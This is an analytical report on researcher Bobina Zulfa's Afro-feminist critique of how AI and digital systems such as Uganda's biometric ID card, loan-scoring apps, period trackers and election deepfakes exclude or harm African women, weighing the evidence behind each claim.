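# Bobina Zulfa on how AI systems harm and exclude African women

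## Bobina Zulfa's work and the Afro-feminist approach behind it

Bobina Zulfa is a researcher on data and digital rights, known for her work at Pollicy, a feminist technology organisation in Kampala, Uganda. She writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects African women, and asks whom its makers leave out, whom they profile and watch, and who profits. She uses the term AI broadly, and her examples include national identity cards linked to fingerprints, software that scores loan applicants, period-tracking apps and video platforms.

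Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists Zulfa as Pollicy's Data and Digital Rights Researcher in its database of people working on AI and justice. The artist and technologist Neema Iyer founded Pollicy, according to her Mozilla profile, *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*. The organisation studies how new technology affects society and looks for ways data could improve public services, so Zulfa's criticism comes from a group that wants some of this technology to work.

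Pollicy began its research series on African women and AI in 2021 under Sandra Nabulega, according to its *African Women in AI*. The series ended with a third paper, *Pivots, Perseverances & Pleasures*, by Borokini, Nyamawire and colleagues (2022). It came before Zulfa's papers and is not her work.

### Her main texts

Zulfa's earliest contribution here is a talk she gave on 30 November 2022, at a session Pollicy held in Addis Ababa during the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. She was helping to write a framework for governing AI and wanted comments on it. The record of her talk, IGF's *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022), is a live-caption transcript with many errors, such as "policy" for "Pollicy", so its exact wording may be unreliable.

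A background paper by Amber Sinha and Zulfa, *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* (the Principles paper), followed in 2023. Sinha, an Indian researcher on law and technology, was directing research at Pollicy's data institute at the time of the forum. The paper is conceptual, with eight case studies drawn from existing research and journalism and no original fieldwork. Its credits page lists Sinha and Zulfa for the research and writing, and Favour Borokini and Zulfa for the original concept. One online catalogue lists the authors as Zulfa and Borokini (2023), but the paper's own credits are more reliable.

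Later that year, Sinha and Zulfa (2023) published *Towards Afro-feminist AI* (the Handbook), a short policy guide that gives regulators tables of questions to ask about a proposed system. It too contains no new data. Some of its regulatory material builds on Sinha's earlier research for Mozilla and for an association of Pacific Rim universities, so the Handbook's rules are not Zulfa's work alone.

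*Unlocking the Power in Gender Data*, cited as Bobina (2024) with her names in reverse order, is the only one of these texts based on evidence Zulfa gathered first-hand, and the only long one she wrote alone. It draws on twelve interviews and four focus groups in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia. Zulfa acknowledges that most of the respondents knew little about gender data or data governance, and she warns that the findings do not generalise to the continent. She does not dwell on a further limit, which is that the respondents she describes are policymakers, lawyers, journalists, human rights defenders, analysts and regulators. They can report on how institutions handle data about women, but they are a poor substitute for the women "at the fringes" whom her work is about.

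The latest text is an essay, "Another false dawn for Africa?", which the feminist site GenderIT.org published in November 2025. It grew out of a talk Zulfa gave that September at an internet freedom conference in Windhoek, Namibia. The Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, carries the essay's opening (APC (2025)), where she writes that years of research have left her "apprehensive" about whether AI will serve an inclusive society in Africa. The essay makes a policy argument against the belief that AI will develop the continent and does not report new findings.

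### Afro-feminism and intersectionality

Zulfa takes the term "Afro-feminist" from Sylvia Tamale, the Ugandan scholar who wrote *Decolonization and Afro-feminism*. In the Principles paper, Sinha and Zulfa describe Afro-feminism as building its own theories from the varied lives of African women and using them to oppose every form of domination these women face, whether through patriarchy, race, sexuality or global imperialism.

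On their account, mainstream Western feminist theory calls for deconstruction, which means exposing the limits of arrangements that pass for reality. Afro-feminism adds a second step, reconstruction, in which African women reclaim their dignity, reassert their right to decide for themselves, and stop treating Western ways of knowing as the standard. Applied to AI, deconstruction would show that a system was designed around the lives of people other than African women, and reconstruction would involve asking what African women would build and on whose ideas.

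The Handbook gives an example of such an idea from Rwanda. After the 1994 genocide, an international tribunal tried individuals, but Rwandans also used *gacaca*, a traditional form of justice that involved victims, offenders and their neighbours and aimed more at reconciliation than punishment. Sinha and Zulfa draw from this the idea that communities, as well as individuals, could hold rights over data.

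Communal tradition does not guarantee that women benefit, though, as an example from Zulfa's own panel in Addis Ababa shows. Kristophina Shilongo, a Namibian researcher then at Research ICT Africa, described a conservation scheme in Namibia whose organisers appealed to Ubuntu, the ethic that a person exists through other people, when they put shared resources under local control. They realised only later that men alone were benefiting. Sinha told the IGF audience that individual choice should take precedence when it conflicts with collective choice. Both remarks suggest that the feminist half of "Afro-feminist" is necessary, since an appeal to African values alone could leave women no better off.

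Zulfa also relies on intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as sex, race, poverty and language combine, so nobody can understand one of them alone. In the gender data study, she credits the idea to Tamale and to the American scholars Kimberlé Crenshaw and Patricia Hill Collins.

Uganda's national identity card, the *Ndaga Muntu*, shows how disadvantages can combine. Sinha and Zulfa take the facts from *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 human rights report. Most people without a card lived in the countryside, where registering meant a long journey and costs that many struggled to meet. Women were less likely than men to have one, for reasons such as not knowing about the process and lacking the required documents. Yet Ugandans need the card for healthcare, welfare payments, a SIM card or a passport. If the government dropped the fee, a poor woman in a distant village would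 still have to make the journey. If it sent a registration team to her village, she might still have no papers to show them. A remedy designed for "women" or for "rural people" alone could therefore fail to help her.

This case is strong evidence about compulsory digital systems and weaker evidence about AI specifically. Sinha and Zulfa count biometric identity systems among the AI that African governments use, but the exclusion here happens at the registration desk, and a paper card with the same rules would exclude the same people.

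They also concede that intersectional analysis is hard because there are so many factors and some change over time. They propose that policymakers go to the people affected (gig workers, in their example), work out with them which identities and problems matter, classify the harms accordingly, and repeat the exercise as needed. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle who decides when the people consulted disagree. Zulfa's own practice is also narrower than the theory, since the gender data study treats gender as binary.

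### The universal user, and power as well as bias

Zulfa summarized the intersectional argument in Addis Ababa. She said that a black African woman who uses an online platform faces structural barriers of race, sex, limited means of access, and language all at once. "Barely any" African languages were included in the models then in development. Developers still build for a universal user, she said, even though "there is no such thing as a universal user." She also criticized companies for racing to build the next system, with few stopping to ask who needs what.

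Hardly any engineer would deny the literal claim. It becomes a stronger criticism when combined with the Principles paper, in which Sinha and Zulfa describe developers designing for a supposed universal user first and adding features for marginalised people afterwards. Adding those features late would be a reasonable way to save money if the default were truly neutral, but if it already fits some people much better than others, those who need the additions are at a disadvantage while they wait. A defender of general-purpose systems could reply that adapting one product built for everybody is often cheaper than building many separately, an argument Zulfa did not address at the forum. Her remark about languages is also a claim about 2022, made on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT but before the release.

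Irene Mwendwa of Pollicy, who was moderating the panel, then asked Yolanda Lannquist whether AI's problems should "be approached as power issues and not just bias". Lannquist worked for the Future Society, a non-profit that had helped Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia write national AI strategies. She answered mostly about inclusion, saying that cheaper internet access and smartphones would bring more people online, and that AI systems would become less biased as these people's data reached them. She then invited others to speak about power, but Mwendwa was short of time and moved on.

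That answer treats the problem as a shortage, as did much of the session. An outside summary, Digital Watch's *Afro-feminist AI governance; challenges and lessons* (2022), lists five causes. Four are shortages of data, devices, knowledge and the capacity to enforce rules. Only one, the one-sided contracts through which companies control data, is plainly about power. Sinha raised it and warned that even giving people ownership of their data could backfire by making the data another thing to trade in an unequal market.

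Sinha and Zulfa later explained more fully why they see the problem as one of power. African women are scarce in datasets, they write, and developers usually excuse this by saying the data is expensive to collect. But someone decided not to spend the money, and the people affected had no part in that decision. Collecting more data is the remedy if the problem is bias, but if the problem is power, it might make things worse, depending on who holds the data.

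An audience member from Johannesburg gave the best example, the dispute over CloudWalk, a facial recognition company that had signed a deal in Zimbabwe. He asked whether the project was mass surveillance or a way for the company to train its software to recognise African faces, and who owned the data. Software trained on Zimbabwean faces might well make fewer mistakes in recognising them, but it would also be better at tracking people in public.

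### Two challenges from the audience

The same man raised two difficulties for the approach. He said that much of the visible writing on race and gender is about the United States, and that relations between race and gender are different in South Africa, India or Namibia. He asked how African researchers could use that work critically and still stay rooted where they live. He also saw a risk that they would marginalise themselves: "We focus on the margin, we don't focus on the big questions." He meant this as a friendly concern, and acknowledged that their framework might bring something new to large topics such as the fragmentation of the internet.

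Shilongo replied politely that people have "weaponized" the question about American theory "against us as Africans". She argued that Afro-feminist thought does not exist apart from the way race and feminism take shape in America or elsewhere, and that the different perspectives inform one another. The man had not denied that the traditions are connected. He wanted to know which American ideas apply poorly elsewhere and how to tell, and she did not say. On the question of margins, she similarly answered that African frameworks already belong to a global conversation, which leaves open whether they address its biggest questions.

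Zulfa spoke next, with the session already over time, and addressed questions from two women rather than replying directly to the man from Johannesburg. One had asked how Tamale's work and other African feminist writing could enter policy, and the other had asked about colonialism. Zulfa called the existing Afro-feminist scholarship "a blueprint" for Pollicy's work, though she noted how little of it there is, and described the extraction of data from Africa as neocolonial.

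Her texts partly answer his first point. They take their account of domination from Tamale, and most of their cases are African. But their account of technology relies heavily on American writers, including Joy Buolamwini on biased algorithms, Shoshana Zuboff on surveillance and Meredith Broussard on faith in technical fixes. Sinha came closest to a real answer at the forum when he proposed putting anti-colonialism at the centre. He said that digital identity and facial recognition often repurpose colonial technologies. That gives India and Africa a common starting point that does not depend on the United States.

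The best reply to the worry about self-marginalisation came three years later, from Ololade Faniyi and Mwendwa. At a webinar described in the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), they presented African feminism as a method of criticism rather than one more identity for AI ethics to include. If a rule is supposed to hold for everybody but fails for African women, the rule is at fault. This seems right, but the critic must still address the general rule, and Zulfa's record there is mixed. In her 2025 essay, she challenges the development policy of a whole continent. In the Handbook, however, she and Sinha dismiss the fear that AI could cause human extinction, arguing that AI systems are "essentially statistical models". That dismissal was too quick in 2023 and looks weaker now, although their arguments about identity cards and contracts don't depend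 on it.

### Left out, or harmed inside

Zulfa's criticisms fall into two groups. Some concern women whom AI systems leave out because they are missing from the data, the software does not work in their languages, or they cannot reach the service. Others concern women whom the systems include but harm through profiling, surveillance, consent they could not withhold, or exploitative work. Zulfa does not sort her work this way, but this report does because the remedies can conflict. Collecting more data about women, for example, may fix an omission but also expose them to whoever holds the data. Some cases belong in both groups. A Ugandan woman may be unable to get healthcare without the identity card, but getting one means giving the state her biometric data.

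## How women are left out of data, languages and digital services

A woman can be excluded from an AI system at several points. If developers have no data about women like her, their model will probably make more mistakes about her. She may be unable to use the finished service because she can't read its language or has no phone, or an official may turn her away because she lacks a document. One exclusion can also lead to another. A woman who can't register a SIM card builds up no mobile-money history, so lenders' models won't learn about women like her.

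### Who gets recorded

Sinha and Zulfa accuse developers of using cost as an excuse for leaving out African women, but they cite no developer who has said this, and the cost is real. Zulfa acknowledges in the later gender data study that large datasets are expensive to collect and store, which gives corporations, governments and elite universities an advantage. The accusation is therefore stronger against a company with billions to spend, whose decision that data about African women costs too much reflects its priorities, than against a startup in Kampala that may just be short of money.

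Sinha and Zulfa cite the Afro-census in Germany as an example of people filling a data gap. It gathered data on Black people there and, in their account, revealed racism that others had long dismissed as a myth. This is encouraging, but collecting enough text, speech or images to train a model is a much bigger job than running a survey that makes a group visible to politicians.

Missing records turn into errors because of how training works. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the examples it receives, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the result. Averages can hide the same group from policymakers. Suppose a country surveys 1,000 women about identity cards and gets these (invented) results:

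| Women surveyed | Number | With a card |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 500 | 470 (94%) |
| Rural, with birth or marriage papers | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Rural, without papers | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All women | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

If 84% of men have a card, sex-disaggregated data (figures reported separately for women and men) would show a gap of four percentage points, which would worry few ministers. The government could close the gap by giving cards to forty more women who live in towns or already have papers, and ninety of the hundred women without papers would still have no card.

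Suppose a lender trains a loan-scoring model on the 800 women who have cards. Only ten of them, or 1.25%, come from the group without papers. The model could be wrong about all ten and still be right about 98.75% of the women in its data. Any mistakes it made about the other ninety wouldn't be counted, because they aren't in the data.

Zulfa calls the information that would help here "gender data". It includes separate totals for women and men, but also the norms and power relations behind the differences. In this example, researchers would need to find out why the hundred women have no papers. Perhaps their parents registered only sons, their husbands keep the documents, or nobody else can mind the children while they queue.

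### What the gender data study found

Zulfa's gender data study used interviews and focus groups, held in French in Côte d'Ivoire and in English in Ghana, Kenya and Zambia, and supplemented them with desk research. It used thematic analysis, in which a researcher picks out recurring topics from what people said and sorts them into sub-themes. This method is good for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are. The study did not cover Uganda, so it provides no evidence about Uganda's identity card.

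Zulfa's main finding is that governments mostly understand gender data as statistics broken down by sex from censuses and big surveys, and that even these are scarce. Zulfa also found barely any policies to ensure that anyone produces or uses them. A respondent from civil society in Ghana had looked through some policies and seen little or nothing about separating data by sex. The respondent said that nobody could tell without such data whether a programme had helped as many women as men: "There's no data to help in doing that assessment."

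That is weak evidence for a conclusion about four countries. The respondent was describing "the few policies that we laid hands on", and Zulfa did not count how many official surveys or datasets report women and men separately. The finding may well be right, but listing what each country's statistics office produces would test it much better.

Zulfa is more convincing about how people decide what is worth counting. She writes that policymakers now take the physical effects of violence against women seriously but still treat online abuse as insignificant. They also tend to rank computational analysis above personal accounts and local knowledge. Funding also affects what gets counted. Much of the work on gender equality depends on donors, mostly from richer countries, and its advocates increasingly have to make a business case, for instance by calculating what violence against women "costs".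 In all four countries, she found a large gap in the available information on how much money goes to gender equality.

Zulfa recommends steady public budgets for gender data, along with research methods such as oral history and storytelling. She doesn't address the difficulty of turning oral histories into statistics. They might well explain why a hundred women have no papers, but a ministry can't add them up, and a dozen of them would be of little use for training a loan-scoring model. Somebody would still have to turn what the women said into questions for a large survey and pay for it.

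### Language and literacy

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training AI systems. Sinha and Zulfa wrote in 2023 that natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, served only about 1% of the world's languages. That would be about 70 of roughly 7,000. They also cited an adult literacy rate of 58.8% for women in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019.

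Being unable to read is a greater barrier for women who speak a low-resource language. Someone who can't read could use a service that lets her speak and answers aloud, but developers need recordings of a language to build one, and low-resource languages lack them. A woman who reads Luganda, a major language of Uganda, but not English could use a translated app, while a woman who reads neither has to wait for a voice service that works in Luganda.

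Sinha and Zulfa add that many contracts for automated systems use male-gendered language, which they think is likely to fit women's lives badly. They give no example, and this seems to me the weakest part of their argument. A contract that a woman can't read is a bigger problem than one with male pronouns, and a decent translation into Luganda or Swahili would remove at least the male pronouns, because each language uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

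The literacy figure is from 2019, and the language count predates today's general-purpose models, which can converse in Swahili and many other languages that earlier tools did not support. Counting languages is also not a very good measure, because a model can accept questions in a language and answer them badly. A better test would be to ask a model the same health or legal questions in English and Luganda, in both speech and writing, and compare the mistakes.

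The best evidence of language and literacy combining to exclude people is in *Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021), the source for Sinha and Zulfa's account of Uganda's identity card. The report found that the paper registration forms existed only in English. One older person in Amudat district who could not write bought a form for 200 shillings (about five US cents) and paid someone to fill it in. The helper made a mistake, so the applicant had to buy another form and pay another helper. Someone else told the researchers that people were afraid to complain because the officials spoke English, which even the village chairperson could not speak. AI played no part in these problems, and a translated form and a patient clerk would have solved most of them.

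Literacy and language also contribute to the gender digital divide, the gap between women and men in owning devices, getting online and using digital services. Identity rules can widen it, since a Ugandan woman who can't register a SIM card may lose access to mobile money and every other service that runs on a phone.

### Uganda's identity card

Cioffi and colleagues came from a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan rights groups. Between November 2020 and May 2021, they interviewed at least 459 people in six districts and the capital: 263 women and older people affected by the card, 162 health workers and administrators, and 34 local officials. They set out to study some of the most marginalised people in the country, so their interviews are good evidence of how exclusion happens but not of how often. The Ugandan groups were also suing the government over the card, which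 is a reason for some caution, although health workers confirmed much of what patients said.

Cioffi and colleagues estimated how many adults lacked a card by comparing the number of cards issued with the projected number of adults. The Auditor General counted 12.7 million cards in 2019 for about 18.9 million adults, which leaves 33% without one. The interior minister's figure for March 2020 was 15.23 million cards for 19.7 million adults, which leaves 23%. These figures don't show a year of progress, because the National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA), which issues the cards, had already claimed 14.6 million in October 2018, more than the auditor found a year later. At least one of these counts was wrong, and Cioffi and colleagues warn that they can't guarantee any of them.

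Neither estimate separates women from men. Sinha and Zulfa write that the report found women less likely to have a card, but in their legal argument Cioffi and colleagues say more cautiously that registration is "arguably more difficult" for women and older people. Their interviews suggest some reasons. Registering could take a week of queuing, and mothers had to leave their children behind. One woman couldn't register in the district where she worked, so she left her farming for several days to travel to her "home" district. Another, born in Congo but long married to a Ugandan, got her card only after her son, the village chairperson, intervened. Men also had difficulties, such as having to leave their cattle to queue, so these accounts make a gender gap plausible but don't measure it.

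The first card was free, although Sinha and Zulfa also blame a "hefty registration fee". People still had other expenses. A return trip by motorcycle taxi cost between 4,000 and 24,000 shillings, and the higher fare was about a seventh of a young rural person's monthly earnings. Some officials wanted bribes. Replacing a lost card or correcting an error cost at least 50,000 shillings, or about $14.

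The card was worth this trouble because many services required it. Aparo, writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA, lists cash grants for the elderly, school grants, land titles, driving permits, bank accounts and voter registration, among others. Public health centres began asking for the card in 2019. Cioffi and colleagues surveyed health workers and found that about 71% of those in public facilities said patients needed one, compared with 30% of those in private facilities.

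Many nurses ignored the rule when someone was ill, but others enforced it. Staff at a health centre in Kayunga told a pregnant woman who was bleeding that they would not treat her without her card. Another centre turned away every expectant mother without a card the day before the researchers came, after NIRA staff told it not to treat them. When a woman without a card was in labour, her grandparents' family borrowed money and sold maize to raise the 300,000 shillings that staff demanded to treat her.

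These cases suggest that the rule harms women even if they hold cards as often as men do, since women are the ones who need antenatal care. The rule is especially bad for pregnant teenagers, because Ugandans could not get the card until they turned 18, yet a quarter of girls aged 15 to 19 had already begun having children.

### How much of this is AI?

Most of the exclusion happened at the registration desk. At the health centres, a nurse looked at a plastic card and copied its number into a paper booklet. The harm came from the rule that made treatment depend on the card.

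The grant for people over 80 was more automated. Its administrators took their list of eligible people from NIRA's database, so an error in someone's recorded age could disqualify her without anyone looking at her case. One woman's voter card gave her birth year as 1926, but her identity card gave it as 1942. Cioffi and colleagues report that errors or failed registration affected at least 50,000 older people. At one point they describe this as half of all Ugandans over 80, but it is about a quarter of their own population figure of 197,700. The failure was serious, but checking a recorded birth date against a fixed age limit does not involve machine learning.

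Biometric systems are closer to AI, because software that matches fingerprints or finds a face in a picture uses pattern recognition. They caused problems for women that a paper card would have avoided. Women in Amudat who harvested aloe for a living had hands so rough that the scanners couldn't read their fingerprints. A 93-year-old woman in Busia never got a card because the camera system rejected her photograph four times, which the staff blamed on her grey hair.

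### What has changed since 2021

In April 2022, the two Ugandan groups and a health policy organisation sued in the High Court to make the government accept other identification for essential services, according to Unwanted Witness' *Civil Society sues Government over Ndaga Muntu National ID* (2022). The court later agreed to take a brief from three more rights groups, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda court accepts brief from rights groups on digital ID case*, but this procedural ruling did not decide whether the card requirement was lawful. In September 2026, one of the claimants, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights, was still asking the government for alternatives. Its statement, *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026), describes the card as mandatory for vital public services.

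The government has meanwhile tried to register everyone. In May 2025 it began a mass enrolment drive, down to the parish level, that added about 6.4 million people to the register against a target of 17.2 million. NIRA's director told Nabakooza (2026, *NIRA register reaches 36.15 million people*) that the register held 36.15 million people, or nearly 77% of the population, by late August 2026. Estimates of the number still unregistered range from nine million to 10.9 million.

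Registration doesn't always lead to a usable card, either. NIRA had printed about 15.4 million new cards but handed out only about ten million, according to The Observer's *NIRA stuck with 5.4 million uncollected national IDs* (2026). It had just 201 permanent staff serving the public. Members of parliament also relayed complaints from people who had collected their new cards but found that NIRA had not activated their details or linked them to other government systems.

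According to ISER, correcting a mistake can now cost up to 200,000 shillings (about $57). Someone living at Uganda's national poverty line spends that much in about 55 days. If the correction requires legal steps, the total can approach a million shillings.

The 23% of people now missing from the register can't be compared directly with the 23% to 33% of adults who had no card in 2021 to judge whether coverage has improved. The new figure includes children, and some people on the register have no card. The 2026 figures also don't separate women from men, so five years after Cioffi and colleagues reported, they don't show whether Ugandan women are less likely than men to have an identity card. This illustrates Zulfa's complaint about missing data better than anything in the gender data study.

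### Matching the check to the risk

Sinha and Zulfa propose that identity checks should be stricter for riskier services. People would prove only something general, such as their age range, to use a low-risk service, and would have to identify themselves more specifically for a high-risk one. This would protect privacy. It would also help people without an identity card, as long as the government accepted other evidence.

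In the pilot years of Uganda's grant for older people, a village chairperson could vouch for someone's age by asking which local events she remembered. For an antenatal check-up, a woman arguably needs to prove only that she is pregnant.

It is hard to decide who should grade the risk. Health workers told Cioffi and colleagues that the card was meant to stop foreigners, especially Congolese, from using medicine intended for Ugandans. A government that shares this worry could classify every clinic visit as high-risk and keep its current rules. The proposal would be stronger if it also required officials to weigh the harm of refusing someone by mistake, because a bleeding Ugandan woman could die if she is turned away, whereas treating a Congolese woman would use up some of Uganda's medicine.

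The government can accept other evidence of identity, as it has already done under pressure. On 2 March 2021, the health minister announced that people would need the national ID to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The two Ugandan groups sued three days later, and CHRGJ (2021), the New York University centre that worked with them, credits the lawsuit with the government's quick reversal. By 9 March, the ministry had agreed to accept passports, driving licences and work permits, or the word of a local official or village health team.

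## How women inside the systems are profiled, watched and exploited

A Ugandan woman with an identity card, a phone and a mobile-money account is no longer missing from the data. But Zulfa argues that companies and governments can then use what they learn about her in ways she can't see or refuse.

In the Principles paper, Sinha and Zulfa trace these problems to datafication, the turning of parts of life that nobody used to record into data that others can analyse and sell. A watch that logs a woman's pulse and sleep creates information that didn't exist before, whereas a clinic that types up its paper records only stores the same information in a new form. Once she agrees to the terms of service, a company can collect her data. It compares her records with other users', sorts her into a category such as "probably pregnant" or "likely to repay", and keeps monitoring her in case the category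 changes. It can then sell advertisers access to her, or decide what to offer her and at what price.

Sinha and Zulfa accept that users may benefit, for example from more relevant advertising. But they write that a few very large companies keep most of the money, and that smaller AI startups copy these companies' practices and come to see those practices as harmless.

### Consent between unequal parties

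Sinha and Zulfa argue that consent, which companies usually cite to justify collecting personal data, is legitimate only between people who are free and equal. They draw on feminist analyses of sexual violence, which examine the power one person holds over another before treating a "yes" as agreement. For example, a woman who says yes to her boss because she fears losing her job has not freely agreed.

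They find similar problems in data agreements. The contract is a standard form that the user can't negotiate. People may agree under pressure, or because they have seen so many requests for permission that they no longer read them. The language may be impossible to understand. Sometimes users appear to have a choice but have no way to opt out.

"Free and equal" is too demanding a test, though. Passengers can't negotiate with airlines, and hardly anyone thinks this makes every plane ticket invalid. A more usable test of meaningful consent is whether people understand the terms and can refuse them without losing something essential. Many apps fail this test because their users don't understand the terms, and clearer terms would help. Uganda's identity card also fails, but clearer terms wouldn't help there because a woman who refuses to give her fingerprints may lose access to healthcare.

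Another of their cases, African video creators on YouTube and TikTok, fits less well. The platforms set the pay per view, and Sinha and Zulfa write that African creators get much less than creators elsewhere. But a creator in Kampala may understand this perfectly and object to the rate itself. Part of the difference probably comes from advertisers, who tend to pay less to reach poorer audiences.

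### Period apps and loan scores

Period-tracking apps need intimate data because they predict periods from the dates of earlier ones. Sinha and Zulfa write that most of the widely used health apps for women have unclear or deceptive consent terms, and that much of the data reaches third parties for advertising. They rely partly on a 2022 Mozilla review that put a privacy warning on 18 of 25 popular period and pregnancy trackers.

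Sinha and Zulfa argue that a company that protects users only by removing their names before sharing data reduces privacy to anonymity and leaves women open to profiling. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has nameless records from 10,000 women. In 600 of them, the woman logged no period for six weeks and searched for nausea remedies, and 480 of those 600 women (80%) later recorded a pregnancy. When a new user shows the same pattern, the company can label her "probably pregnant" and sell that guess, even if she has told nobody. Keeping her own data out of the original records would not have prevented this, because the company learned the pattern from other women's nameless data.

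In her gender data study, Bobina Zulfa also says that data protection laws in the four countries it covers focus on information that identifies someone and leave anonymised and aggregated data unregulated. She says the same about data in which codes replace names. That claim is probably too strong, since European law, which many African statutes draw on, still treats such data as personal. Existing law might also apply at a later step, because a label on one woman's account is information about her even if the 10,000 records are anonymous.

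The mechanism is plausible, but Sinha and Zulfa don't identify any African woman harmed by such a profile. Their evidence is about what popular apps do with data, and they don't say how many African women use those apps.

Lending apps can do more direct damage, because a woman's category determines whether she gets a loan. Sinha and Zulfa write that borrowers can't find out how a model reached their score and have no way to appeal. No one is legally required to use these apps, but Sinha and Zulfa warn in the Handbook that borrowers will have few other options once enough lenders adopt them.

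A score could be wrong if it is based on a shared phone. At the IGF session, Shilongo said that many victims of domestic violence in southern Africa have no phone of their own and share one with their abuser. If such a woman applied for a loan, a model that used the phone's payment history might count his missed payments against her. She could quickly point out the mistake if she saw it, but she would be told only that her application was refused.

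Sinha and Zulfa don't compare opaque credit scores with the alternatives. A bank might demand land as security, and a loan officer can turn a woman down for a bad reason without telling her what it was, so a score could be an improvement for some borrowers. Checking this would require figures on approvals, interest rates and defaults for women and men, before and after lenders adopted the models, and neither paper has any.

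### Surveillance and self-censorship

Zulfa told the IGF audience that a number of anti-poverty programmes in Africa had ended up watching the villages they were supposed to help, to track their progress. She called this a violation of privacy and dignity but didn't name any of the programmes. Some monitoring is unavoidable, since a government can't tell whether cash grants reduce hunger without finding out what people eat. Her charge is hard to judge without knowing which programmes she meant, because a yearly survey of volunteers is far less intrusive than a system that tracks every household's spending.

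Shilongo gave a more precise example: some projects in southern Africa track wildlife by its footprints. Some communities move with the animals (the transcript is garbled but almost certainly refers to the San), so anyone who can see where the herd is can also tell where these people are, even though the data doesn't seem personal.

In the gender data study, Zulfa writes that governments usually deploy facial recognition in the name of security, and that such automated systems are making surveillance seem normal. Her evidence about the effects comes from a focus group in Zambia, where one participant said that activists and marginalised people did not know whether their private messages and emails were safe. The participant added that human rights defenders feared surveillance because they spoke out, and that many ended up "self censoring themselves".

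This is one person's description of other people's fears, and it concerns messages more than cameras. It also doesn't show that women censor themselves more than men do. Still, people may keep quiet even if nobody is reading their messages, and events in Uganda make the fear reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026) records that in August 2025 a court sentenced Juma Musuuza to 12 months in prison over TikTok posts about President Museveni, his son and Anita Among, the Speaker of Parliament. The posts were public, so the case is evidence of the danger of speaking openly, but it is little help in judging whether the state reads private messages.

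### Privacy in public places

Sinha and Zulfa also criticise a "spatial" understanding of privacy, in which a person has a right to privacy at home but loses it in public. They compare this to men's excuses for catcalling, which assume that a woman accepts whatever happens to her by walking down the street. Online, the spatial view implies that a woman who posts a photograph or an opinion has given up any claim to privacy. They think the right should belong to the person and apply wherever she goes.

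Sinha and Zulfa's main example is women journalists, who use the internet to reach an audience and support one another. These journalists face threats, sexual abuse, comments about their bodies and doxing (publishing someone's address or other private details). Sinha and Zulfa call this harassment a direct violation of privacy and write that it has damaged the journalists' mental health and led them to censor themselves.

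Doxing violates privacy. Insulting a journalist's body is cruel, and it is harassment whether or not it reveals anything private, so a law against one wouldn't necessarily stop the other. A right to privacy that applies everywhere also needs limits, or a minister could use it to stop a journalist from photographing a bribe.

Secret filming supports their view better. According to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026), men are using camera glasses to record women in everyday settings and posting the footage. A woman who accepts that other customers in a shop will see her has not agreed to appear in a stranger's video.

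A scandal in Ghana and Kenya is less useful for testing the idea, because even the spatial view would normally protect a woman from being filmed in a bedroom. Capital FM's *Russian ‘pick-up artist’ accused of secretly filming women in Ghana and Kenya* (2026) describes reports that a man filmed sexual encounters and shared them online, though officials had not confirmed that he used camera glasses. Gikonyo, writing for the University of Pretoria, rightly argues that choosing to spend time with someone is not consent to secret filming.

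The spatial view works least well for AI-made sexual images. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026) explain in *Geographies of Hope* that software can produce these images from photographs that are already public, without an intimate picture to start from. Nobody has to enter the woman's home or open her messages. They cite a count of 95,820 deepfakes (realistic fake videos) worldwide in 2023, in which 98% were pornographic and 99% of the victims were women.

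### AI-made images in Uganda's election

More local evidence comes from *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026), a Pollicy report that Zulfa did not write. It draws on monitoring by women's and digital rights groups in four countries. In the campaign before Uganda's January 2026 election, someone put the face of a young woman seeking a youth seat in parliament onto another person's body in a compromising video. Her supporters called it a deepfake, while her critics suggested that she had leaked it herself for publicity. So she had to deny both that the video was real and that she had spread it.

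Other fakes showed Rebecca Kadaga, a former Speaker, as gravely ill. Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda’s 2026 elections* (2026) describes an AI-made image that supposedly showed her after an airlift to a Nairobi hospital. Most commenters wished her a quick recovery, apparently without noticing that the image was fake, but some said she should die.

These cases show that the abuse happens, but they cannot reliably show how often. Nyamwire and Iyer write that the monitors recorded fewer deepfakes of men, but acknowledge that they lack the data for a proper comparison. The monitors were looking for attacks on women, so they were likely to find more of them. Some of the examples are not sexual, such as a fake recording of Among criticising the president. Two of the three Tanzanian videos were real footage from Kenya and Nepal with false captions.

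The report also links this abuse to the language gap. Platforms were slow to respond, particularly to fakes in local languages that their automated moderation couldn't interpret accurately. If AI handles a woman's language badly, she may therefore get worse service from it and less protection from people who misuse it.

Ugandan law offers women little help. Global Voices reports that Uganda has no specific law against technology-facilitated abuse of women, and that the authorities have instead used the Computer Misuse Act against feminist critics such as Stella Nyanzi. CIPESA's *Why Digital Security Training Is No Longer Optional for Ugandan Journalists* reports that police have even arrested women whose private images were leaked and made them explain how the pictures got online. By contrast, the student who faked the Speaker's voice pleaded guilty.

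### Data colonialism and data labour

Zulfa uses the term data colonialism for the claim that taking data from poorer countries for foreign profit continues colonial extraction. In the Principles paper, she and Sinha argue that companies in richer countries own the datasets and computers, and so receive most of the wealth that AI creates. A Kenyan policymaker in the gender data study worried that foreign companies build products from the open data governments publish, and may then sell those products back to the same governments.

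The comparison with colonial extraction is weaker for data, because a company that copies a hospital's records leaves the originals in place, while a colonial power that took copper left less of it behind. Patients lose control over the copies and a share of the profit. The comparison fits labour and minerals better, because workers can't get their hours back and mined ore can't be put back.

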